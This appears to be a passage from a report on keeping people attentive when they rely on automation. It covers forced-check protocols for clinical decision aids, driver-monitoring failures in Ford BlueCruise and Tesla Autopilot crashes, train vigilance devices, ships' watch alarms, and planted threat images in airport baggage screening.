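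### A protocol for a hospital

The evidence supports asking people for a first judgement where they can make a good one, and interrupting them again only when they disagree with the aid. For example, a hospital might use an aid that recommends a drug and a dose for 400 prescriptions a week. It could apply this protocol to the 80 prescriptions with the highest stakes, such as those for children, for patients with failing kidneys and for drugs with a narrow margin of safety. It could also include a random 16 of the other 320, to keep doctors in practice and to check whether the supposedly routine cases are as safe as the hospital thinks. The protocol would then cover 24 per cent of prescriptions.

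| Step | Cases a week | Time for each | Time a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor enters a drug and a dose, then sees the aid's recommendation | 96 | 60 seconds | 96 minutes |
| If the two differ, the doctor opens the kidney result, weight and allergy record, and enters the value that settles the matter | 19 | 90 seconds | 29 minutes |
| If nothing settles it, the doctor rings a pharmacist | 5 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
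| Total | | | 150 minutes |

The software does not pass the doctor's answer to the aid, and in an emergency the doctor can skip every step. The times are assumptions, and a hospital should replace them by timing its own staff. They average 94 seconds per covered case, close to the 92 seconds in the stricter analysis by Everett and colleagues. Covering all 400 prescriptions would take more than ten hours a week instead of two and a half. Using an aid can itself take time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 added about 119 seconds per case for 92 physicians, although their scores rose by 6.5 percentage points.

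Whether that is too much depends on how many errors the protocol prevents. If the aid is wrong in one high-stakes case in 50, and the protocol reduces the share of wrong advice that doctors follow by 16 percentage points, as the forcing steps did with the meals, it will prevent one error in about 310 cases. With 80 such cases a week, doctors would spend about eight hours a month to prevent roughly one error, which is worthwhile if that error is a serious overdose. If the aid is wrong in one routine case in 500, preventing each error takes about 80 hours, which is hard to justify when most of those errors would do little harm.

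By the same calculation, if the protocol also led doctors to reject correct advice five percentage points more often, they would reject about 15 more correct recommendations for each wrong one they avoided following. The second step should limit this, because it makes doctors check both their own answer and the aid's against the record. Before adopting the protocol, a hospital should pilot it and count how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

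### How forced checks fail

People start confirming out of habit when the answer is almost always yes, because pressing "confirm" without reading saves time and is seldom wrong. Hospital data on how quickly this happens are hard to find, but software work offers a close parallel. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described approving a program's commands without examining them. In the experiment that followed, 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail but often missed defects that passed them, while feeling highly confident. Many had made checks of their own, but ones that could not have revealed the defect.

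A confirmation step should therefore ask for something that people cannot supply without looking, such as the last four digits on the wristband, rather than "Are you sure?". It should also be rare. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) proposes that home medication systems require explicit confirmation only for unusual actions with serious consequences. For routine actions with serious consequences, the system would act and give the user an immediate chance to undo or review. That suits a wrong entry in a medication log, but a drug that has reached the bloodstream cannot be undone, and people can only undo an error they have noticed. The study's 53 participants rated how each arrangement felt to use, so it does not show which one catches more errors.

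People can become as careless in entering a first judgement as in confirming advice. In the veterinary study, every answer was preset to "no", so a radiologist in a hurry could have revealed the AI's results without entering anything. The radiologists don't seem to have done this, since they changed very few answers afterwards, and anyone who had left the presets alone would have had to change many. The temptation to rush is stronger in daily work, particularly if an alert would flag a hasty "normal". Removing the preset answers and asking for a location or a dose makes a careless entry harder. A hospital can also check whether first answers have become faster and less accurate since the aid was introduced.

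People who have already committed to an answer may also reject correct advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments to judge chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and then showed them the AI's marks, which were always correct. Doctors at first missed a collapsed lung in 339 readings. After seeing the AI's mark, they ordered a scan in 211 of these but not in the other 128 (38 per cent). The figures are rough because 30 per cent of all the paired answers were inconsistent with each other. The study also does not prove that answering first caused the rejections, because no group saw the AI's marks from the start.

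Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, similarly found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these agreed with their own judgement. A system that asks people for their own judgement first therefore needs a rule for handling disagreements. Asking the doctor to find the fact that decides between the two answers is better than asking "Do you want to change your answer?", which invites people to defend their first answer.

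### Why it doesn't suit a driver

A forced check must finish while acting on the advice can still help. A doctor choosing an antibiotic for a stable patient can spend 94 seconds on a check, but a team treating a cardiac arrest cannot. Drivers in the simulator study by Kunze and colleagues had seven seconds to avoid a collision and needed just over two to react. At 70 mph, a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds and more than 900 metres in 30 seconds, the delay that Buçinca and colleagues used.

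A driver using partial automation usually has no advice to accept or reject, because the car steers and brakes. If the cruise control fails to slow for a stopped lorry, it may give no signal that could trigger a prompt for the driver's judgement. A confirmation box would also draw the driver's eyes from the road to the screen. Before the driver switches the automation on, the car can prompt deliberate checks, such as whether there are roadworks ahead, but once it is running the driver has to be watching the road already.

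## Monitoring drivers' attention

A driver using partial automation has to keep watching the road, so manufacturers try to detect when the driver stops watching. A driver monitoring system infers from the driver's hands, head or eyes whether they are paying attention. If they don't seem to be, the car issues an attention reminder, an alert to look at the road or hold the wheel. The alerts grow stronger if the driver doesn't respond, and many cars eventually slow down. Some then impose a lockout, which makes the automation unavailable for the rest of the trip.

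In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars studied in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), Autopilot used a sensor to measure the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for some time, the central display showed a grey icon of two hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. This silent stage could last about 15 seconds. The icon then turned red, the light flashed faster, and the car sounded one tone and then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone and slowed down, and the driver could not switch Autopilot on again during that trip. Drivers could end an early reminder by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

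Monitoring drivers' attention can fail even when the sensing is accurate, because the software can misinterpret the sensor's measurements and the driver can satisfy a reminder without paying attention.

### What the sensors measure

| Sensor | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering column or wheel | The driver has just moved the wheel | Whether a still hand is resting on the wheel, or where the driver is looking |
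| Touch sensor in the rim | A hand is on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera that tracks the head | The driver has turned or lowered their head | Whether the eyes have moved while the head faces forward |
| Camera that tracks the eyes | The driver is looking towards the road or away from it | Whether the driver has noticed what is there |

Steering-wheel torque is the weakest of these signals. Before a Tesla crashed in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had registered force from the driver for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. That figure doesn't show whether his hands were resting on the wheel or off it the rest of the time. The sensor also raises false alarms. In the Autopilot study, 52 per cent of the reminders that went no further than the first stage began when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel.

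An eye-tracking camera comes closer to measuring attention, but people can look at a hazard without detecting it, especially when they don't expect one. The NTSB cites two laboratory experiments in which people briefly saw road scenes. In one, half the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers needed about a quarter to half a second to judge 80 per cent of the scenes correctly. In the other, only 1 per cent of scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards. A car standing in a motorway lane late at night is at least as rare, so a driver may fail to detect it in a glance long enough for the camera to register.

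The camera in the Fords that crashed in 2024 wasn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford had a separate drowsiness detector, but it relied on variability in the driver's steering, so it stopped working when the driver switched on the automation.

### The San Antonio crash

On 24 February 2024, at 9.48 pm, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10 using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda was standing in the middle lane. The NTSB could not establish why, although the Honda driver's blood alcohol was roughly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. Seconds earlier, another motorist had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, and neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered away. The Honda's driver died.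 The Ford's driver told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

The road was lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. Ford's system had twice alerted the driver to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. At the second alert, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead. The driver must have looked up, because the alert stopped, but he then looked back at the screen.

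For the last 5 seconds, the car recorded the direction of his gaze five times a second.

| | Screen | Road | Screen | Road | Screen | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 seconds and at the road for 1, but the system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The car had the factory-installed version, BlueCruise 1.0, which treated a driver as distracted only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away. A 0.2-second look at the road, the length of a single reading, restarted the count, so he could have continued this pattern indefinitely without setting off an alert.

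No look at the screen lasted longer than the 2 seconds that US guidelines for in-car devices recommend as a maximum. Shorter looks can still be dangerous. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers had looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average, and none crashed. All the drivers were steering for themselves, so the study doesn't show how much slower they would have been with automation.

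### Counting repeated glances

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, has stricter rules for monitoring systems in cars that seek its top ratings. The table compares Ford's rule with the Euro NCAP protocol, as summarised by the NTSB.

| | Ford BlueCruise 1.0 | Euro NCAP | San Antonio driver, last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
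| Total time looking away before an alert | No limit | 10 seconds in any 30 | 4 seconds |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | None longer than 0.4 seconds |

The last 5 seconds alone would not have triggered an alert under either set of rules. But if the driver had kept glancing in the same way, he would have reached Euro NCAP's 10-second limit after a little over 12 seconds.

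Where the driver was looking earlier is less certain, because the car recorded his individual glances for only 5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, counting the final 4 seconds and the two looks of 5 to 8 seconds each that set off the alerts. But the first alert came 29 seconds before the impact, so most of the look that caused it fell outside the last 30 seconds. The 14 to 20 seconds were therefore spread over about 34 to 37 seconds, and the documented time looking away within the last 30 is about 10 to 13 seconds. The true figure could be higher, because nobody knows where he was looking between the documented looks.

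Euro NCAP's rules would still have alerted him sooner. The 3-second limit would have brought each alert forward by at least 2 seconds. He would also have reached the limit for repeated looks away by the second alert, unless he had looked at the road for 2 seconds between the two alerts. That limit might have produced another warning in the last 5 seconds, but the 3 seconds before them were not recorded, and a 2-second look at the road in that time could have restarted the count.

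An earlier alert might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver had already responded to an alert 8 seconds before the crash. The stronger argument for the stricter rule is that it would have required him to keep looking at the road for 2 seconds, in which the Ford, at nearly 75 mph, would have travelled about 220 feet. Looking for that long would have given him a much better chance of noticing that the Honda wasn't moving.

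### The Philadelphia crash

The second driver seemed to be looking at the road the whole time. On 3 March 2024, at 3.16 am, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise through roadworks on Interstate 95. A disabled Toyota Prius stood in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, but the Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph, again without braking, and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

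Twenty-six seconds before the impact, the system had prompted her to look at the road, and 3 seconds later it registered that she was. For the last 5 seconds it recorded, with high confidence, that she was attentive. A still image taken 2 seconds before the impact showed her sitting upright with her eyes open, facing forward and holding a dark object that was probably a phone.

Investigators recreated the driver's position in a similar car and found that the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight. The camera measured the direction of the driver's gaze but couldn't detect objects between her and the road. The NTSB concluded that she could have used her phone without receiving an alert.

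Better monitoring might not have prevented this crash either. Alcohol, and possibly cannabis, had impaired the driver, and she was driving 27 mph over the limit. The swerving car may have hidden the Elantra until a few seconds before the impact. A system that detected phone use, as Euro NCAP also requires, would have addressed only one of the causes.

The NTSB recommended that Ford warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looks at the road from looks at objects in front of it, and time its alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. It asked the US road safety regulator to require the same of all new cars with partial automation. European law already requires distraction warnings in new cars.

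### What the IIHS ratings test

Before Ford's two crashes had been investigated, IIHS had published criteria for how quickly a system should react when a driver's eyes leave the road or their hands aren't ready to steer.

| Time since the driver disengaged | What the system should have done |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Started two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message |
| 20 seconds | Added a third kind of alert or begun to slow the car |
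| 35 seconds | Begun to slow the car |

If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

Of the 14 systems that IIHS tested for its first ratings in March 2024, four met all the criteria for reminders: Lexus Teammate, GM's Super Cruise and two Ford systems, including BlueCruise. Teammate was particularly quick, giving audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and starting to slow the car after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. Only Super Cruise met all the criteria for emergencies, and three systems took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

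No system met every requirement for detecting inattention, though Ford's systems came very close. They reacted at once when something covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with another task. The Mach-E still received a poor overall rating, which also depended on factors such as seat belts and emergency braking.

BlueCruise 1.0 would have issued its first reminder in half the time that IIHS allows, yet it recorded the San Antonio driver as attentive. Both can be true because IIHS's eye-tracking test shows whether a system detects a long look away, but not whether it detects a driver who keeps glancing up. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) specifies that the test driver faces forward and looks down at one point without looking back up. IIHS also tests in daylight and good weather,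 on flat, straight roads, with a driver who wears no sunglasses, whereas both fatal crashes happened at night.

The ratings apply only to the models and software that IIHS tested. The two Tesla systems, for example, had software from before a recall in December 2023, and other manufacturers may also have updated theirs. A company choosing cars for its staff should check the software version. It should also ask the manufacturer whether the system adds up short looks away, and how long a driver must look at the road to reset the count to zero.

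### What drivers learn from reminders

A test with a deliberately inattentive driver shows when the alerts come, but not how ordinary drivers behave once they have learned the timing. Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), therefore lent Model 3 cars for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had an hour and a half of training. The cars ran 12 software versions during the study, from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3. All of them monitored drivers through wheel torque, and Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera for this.

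The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Only 72 reminders went beyond the first stage, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
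| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to avoid the louder alerts. The rate of escalation fell by 64 per cent, although with so few cases the true fall could be between 23 and 83 per cent, but first-stage reminders became 26 per cent more frequent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before they had to respond.

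In the study, first-stage reminders became shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel were no quicker to put one back. Some may have ended reminders faster by other means, such as the dial on the wheel, which ended about one reminder in seven. The common summary that drivers responded more quickly therefore needs qualifying. By week 4, drivers also took both hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder.

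The researchers also coded what drivers were doing from 10 seconds before each reminder to 10 seconds after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The share they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving, while the share they spent looking at the display fell by 8 points. These figures imply that the share they spent looking at the road hardly changed, so the evidence of growing inattention is stronger for their hands and activities than for their eyes.

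The reminders drew drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time before a first-stage reminder, 56 per cent during it and 74 per cent afterwards. The Model 3 has no instrument panel behind the wheel, so drivers had to look at the central display to read the message. A reminder to nudge the wheel can therefore interrupt a driver who is watching the road, and a driver who is reading a phone can respond without looking up.

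The study has serious limits. It had no comparison group without reminders, and the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. The researchers could not code drivers' gaze for about a third of the first-stage reminders, mostly because of darkness or sunglasses. They also examined only the seconds around reminders, so the results don't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

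### The Volvo studies

Studies of another manufacturer's system also found that drivers became less attentive. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for a month. By the end they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS published these corrected figures after finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video.

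IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports a later study of 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. One group had the original software, a second had improved lane centring, and a third had both improved lane centring and improved attention reminders. All versions required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but from the start its members were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system. That result is discouraging for the new reminders, but the researchers had recruited only frequent motorway drivers for the third group, and Ian Reagan, who led the study, said they could not be sure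 that the software explained the differences.

The NTSB also cites 2025 work by Reagan and others, in which newer systems that could steer for longer without interruption led to considerably more secondary activity by drivers than older ones from the same manufacturer. A better system may therefore need stricter monitoring than the one it replaces, because drivers have longer periods when nothing seems to need their attention.

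### Lockouts

A lockout stops the driver from relying on the automation for the rest of the trip, even if the driver learns nothing from it. The Volvo results suggest that this alone is useful, since people did fewer things besides driving when they had to drive unassisted.

The evidence that lockouts also teach drivers is weak. Lockouts in the Autopilot study fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The other four involved three people, too few to show a trend. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless regard slowdowns and lockouts as effective deterrents, particularly for people who repeatedly stop paying attention. The driver with 12 lockouts did respond faster as the weeks went by, which supports their view for that driver, but needing that many in a month means the driver learned slowly.

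Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot on again after a lockout, two of them within 2 seconds. They may have missed the message or not understood it. Their attempts support combining a slowdown with a lockout, because a slowdown alone would have let them carry on as before.

Lockouts can also penalise the wrong behaviour. The driver's hands were visible in nine of the sequences that ended in a lockout, and in eight of those at least one hand was on the wheel when the first reminder began. The hands may have come off later, and drivers were more often busy with other things before an escalation than before a reminder that ended at the first stage. Even so, a manufacturer that imposes lockouts should use a sensor that does not often miss a resting hand. Otherwise, drivers who are complying may see the penalty as a fault in the car.

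### Whether stricter rules would teach better habits

These studies show that drivers learn to get around monitoring, but Mueller and colleagues argue that well-designed safeguards could still shape safer behaviour, because drivers who learned Autopilot's rules within a few weeks could also learn stricter ones. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly said that if people are trained to treat a nudge of the wheel as paying attention, that is what they will do.

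This is a good reply, because what drivers learn depends on what ends the alert. They learn nothing about the traffic from nudging the wheel. If they had to look at the road for 2 seconds instead, the quickest way to avoid an alert would also give them a chance to see a hazard. They might still look without taking much in, but they would have a better chance than the San Antonio driver, whose glances lasted 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

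Stricter rules will also produce more false alarms unless the sensing improves. Ford's system counted only the windscreen as the road, so it classified a driver checking for traffic through a side window as looking away. If the time limit for looking away is too short, the car will interrupt drivers who are doing what they should. Some may then stop using the automation, which would be a commercial problem for the manufacturer but probably wouldn't make driving less safe, because there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

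Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system could also adapt to the driver. The more reminders someone has needed on a trip, and the further those reminders escalated, the earlier the next one might start and the faster it might escalate. An attentive driver would notice little difference, while someone who kept returning to a phone would soon lose the automation. Mueller and colleagues present this as an idea to test, and the studies here did not compare it with a fixed rule.

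According to the NTSB, designing automation to keep drivers involved, for example by sharing the steering with them, is more effective than relying on directives and warnings. Hands-free systems would still need monitoring.

### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

No field study seems to have shown that camera monitoring or lockouts reduce crashes, either in cars with partial automation or in lorry fleets. The studies of Autopilot and the Volvo measured drivers' behaviour, and IIHS rates the design of the systems. Crash investigations can show how monitoring failed, but they leave out the drivers who looked up after a reminder and avoided a crash.

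The changes in the Autopilot study could mean either more or fewer crashes. IIHS notes that the longer a driver's attention wanders, the more likely a crash becomes, so several short lapses may be safer than one long one. But short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use, as the San Antonio glances show.

The 14 drivers in the Autopilot study covered about 12,000 miles. Crashes are too rare for a study of this size to show whether stricter monitoring prevents them. Suppose that cars using partial automation crash once in a million miles, and that stricter monitoring would prevent one crash in five. A trial would then need about 350 million miles with each version of the monitoring to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

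At the same crash rate, a haulage company whose lorries each cover 100,000 miles a year would need about 3,500 lorries in each group for a year. It would also have to keep other changes out of the comparison. If managers began coaching drivers when they installed the cameras, the company could not tell whether the coaching or the cameras had reduced crashes. If the drivers steered for themselves, the result would be evidence about distraction or fatigue rather than reliance on automation.

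Car manufacturers are better placed to run such a trial, because some already update the software across their fleets remotely. A manufacturer could give stricter reminders to a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare the two groups' crashes per mile. The comparison would include crashes in manual driving, because drivers who disliked the reminders might use the automation less. If each car covered 10,000 miles a year, the trial would need about 35,000 cars in each group for a year.

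## Response buttons and planted test events for people on watch

Railways and shipping companies had simpler ways to keep people on watch active before cars had cameras to monitor drivers. Many require them to press a button at intervals, and a brake or an alarm operates if they don't. Airports plant fictitious weapons in the X-ray images of baggage and record which screeners find them. A screener usually has to search the image to find a planted weapon, whereas a train driver can press a button without looking at the track.

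### Buttons in train cabs

A vigilance device in a train cab is a timer that the driver must keep resetting. On one type of locomotive, a crew member has to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. If nobody does, a light flashes, a bell rings and finally the brakes come on. A press shows that somebody in the cab was able to press the button, but not that anyone saw the last signal. Crews of locomotives with such a device have passed signals at danger and gone on pressing the button until a collision was inevitable.

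Pressing the button easily becomes automatic. In an eight-hour shift, the crew makes at least 480 identical presses, and none of them depends on what is happening outside.

A driver can also fall asleep for a few seconds between presses. Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents* describes a train that hit the buffers at King's Cross station in London at about 4 mph. The driver braked briefly, then did nothing for nine seconds before applying the emergency brake. Investigators concluded that he had apparently had a microsleep. With a 60-second timer, a nine-second lapse would overlap the start of the warning at most 15 per cent of the time, and a driver who woke during the warning could still cancel it. A prompt every nine seconds would overlap every such lapse but would require 400 presses an hour.

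RSSB's *High tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers* gives a microsleep as a possible explanation for the 2016 tram derailment at Sandilands in south London, which killed seven people. New Zealand's accident investigators, TAIC, asked the operator Tranz Rail to revise its vigilance device to protect better against short microsleeps, and the company agreed.

Cameras aren't ready to replace the button, though they might eventually. Dunn, Miller and colleagues tested a camera on nine train drivers in a simulator (*Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, 2026). It often lost sight of their faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they tired.

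### Alarms on ships' bridges

A bridge navigational watch alarm also has a timer, but it summons other people instead of applying brakes. Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, a light shows on the bridge after a set period of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer on watch doesn't reset the alarm, it sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, then where the master or a backup officer can hear it after another 15 seconds, and then where other crew members can hear it 90 seconds after that.

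In October 2024 the chief officer of the cargo ship *Kairit* fell asleep on watch off southern Sweden, after sending a seaman on a routine safety check. MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine investigators, says the master came to the bridge at 6.50 am and found alarms ringing and the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading towards the Danish coast. The watch alarm was switched off. At its longest setting, it would have called the master within 12½ minutes of the last reset. A ship at eight knots travels about 1.7 nautical miles in that time. Even with the alarm on, the ship might have strayed almost as far, but the crew would not have had to depend on the master coming up when he did.

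Other investigations also found watch alarms switched off. The chief officer of the *Danio* had probably been asleep for more than three hours when the ship ran aground off north-east England with its alarm permanently off, according to YBW's *Cargo ship ran aground after fatigued watch officer fell asleep*. On the *Ruyter*, the master left the bridge unattended. The alarm could have alerted the chief officer, but it was off, according to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Ruyter* (2018).

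The Maritime Executive's *Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk as Cargo Ship Grounds* reports that the crew of the *BBC Marmara* often disabled their watch alarm because they considered it "an inconvenient distraction". They had also falsified the log to show a lookout who wasn't there. An alarm that demands a response every few minutes is a nuisance to an officer who is awake, so a ship's manager should expect crews to switch it off if they can. A sealed switch, or an automatic record of when the alarm was off, would be harder to get round than a written order.

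Leaving the alarm on is not always enough. After a grounding near the Scottish island of Islay, Latvia's investigators, TAIIB, heard that the alarm had been in use, but it seemed either to have failed or to have been set wrongly.

MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) counts 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since June 2009, when the alarm was first required. Twenty involved an officer alone on watch in darkness or poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. The count doesn't show how often the alarm was off, and it includes no accident rate from before the rule for comparison. As with driver monitoring in cars, investigations also leave out the accidents that working alarms prevented.

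Even a perfect watch alarm would do little to reduce reliance on automation, because an officer who trusts the autopilot can reset the alarm without looking at the sea. A driver can likewise nudge the steering wheel without watching the road.

### Planting threats among real bags

Airports use threat image projection to plant a picture of a bomb, gun or knife in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes the procedure. The software plants an item in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it, since the bag may also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The software also alerts screeners when they miss a planted item.

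| | Button in a train cab | Alarm on a ship's bridge | Planted threat in a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required response | Press within the time limit | Reset within the time limit | Report the threat |
| Does it depend on doing the real task? | No | No | Yes, if the planted item looks real |
| What a response shows | Somebody in the cab could press | Somebody on the bridge could reset it | The screener found this item |
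| How people defeat it | Pressing out of habit | Switching it off, or resetting it out of habit | Learning what planted items look like |

Planting also produces a score for each screener. European rules require retraining for those who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Buser and colleagues compared scores from about 1.2 million planted items, shown to 728 screeners over four years, with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners who found more planted items were also more likely to catch people carrying real prohibited items in the covert tests. This is good evidence that the score measures something useful, although an earlier study that they cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

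The score needs many planted items to be reliable. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 items and reaching 0.9 about 390. If all 728 screeners worked throughout the four years, each met about 34 planted items a month. At that rate, an airport would need about five months of data to reach 0.8 and nearly a year to reach 0.9.

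### Whether planting improves detection

People tend to miss rare targets, and planting extra ones should counter this by making targets seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched screens of letters for a T or an O. Each target appeared in one in ten of the ordinary displays. Planting extra targets raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68 to 76 per cent in one experiment and from 69 to 74 per cent in another, with hardly any false alarms.

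When the experimenters planted only one of the two letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter planted more often, which may explain the difference. They did not look at more items when no target was present. An airport that plants mostly guns may therefore do little to help its screeners find bombs, though real weapons vary more in shape than two letters do.

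These experiments also planted targets far more often than an airport does. In the two-letter experiments, a quarter of all displays were planted, compared with 2.9 per cent of bags at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports on a related method, which inserts a block of images, half of them containing a target. Its effect wears off over a few dozen images. If the effect of single planted items wears off as quickly, the airport's rate of one in every 34 bags may be barely enough, and one in every 100 may be too few.

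Evidence from live screening is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used threat image projection detected more threats than airports that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret. The covert tests show that the score is informative, but they don't show whether planting items made screeners better, because every screener in that study worked with planted items.

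### Planting in medical images

Cancer screening has the same problem of rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Chen and Howe describe an experiment with cytologists, who look for cervical cancer in cell samples. Blocks of images with frequent abnormalities made them more willing to report an abnormality and also better at telling abnormal samples from normal ones. Newly trained baggage screeners improved in the same two ways.

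Chen and Howe's own experiments were less encouraging. They compared standard screening, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements, with a design in which one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted ones. The planted images raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. When the targets resembled tumours, readers in the second design probably found more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent, and readers were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes.

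An increase of that size would mean about 130 more false alarms per 1,000 women. If planting also raised the share of cancers found by ten percentage points, readers would find one more cancer for about every 3,000 women. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their readers were mostly students with no training in mammography, and the design removed the second reader, so planting might still help radiologists who continue to read in pairs. But any hospital that tries it has to count false alarms as well as misses.

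The wording of feedback can increase false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses led people to report too many cancers. An airport creates a similar incentive if it judges screeners only by the share of planted items they find, because a screener can raise that score by reporting every doubtful bag.

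### A hundred planted events for each real one

Suppose a real event occurs once in 10,000 items, and an employer plants a test event once in every 100. The person on watch then sees about 100 planted events for each real one. Suppose also that planting raises the share of real events they catch from 70 to 80 per cent, but raises false alarms from 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary items.

| In 100,000 items | Without planting | With planting |
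|---|---|---|
| Real events | 10 | 10 |
| Planted events | 0 | 1,000 |
| Real events caught | 7 | 8 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |

Catching one more real event requires 1,000 planted events and adds about 1,000 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the event is a bomb and a false alarm means opening a bag, but it would not be for a factory looking for scratched paint. If false alarms did not rise, as in Becker and colleagues' experiments, the only drawback would be the time spent on planted events.

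The ratio also affects trust. About 99 in 100 of the events that someone on watch correctly spots are tests, so they have good reason to assume that the next one is too. Threat image projection limits this danger by telling screeners that an item was fictitious only after they have reported it. An employer who planted faults in a control room would need the same rule, because an operator who could identify tests beforehand might be slow to act on a real fault.

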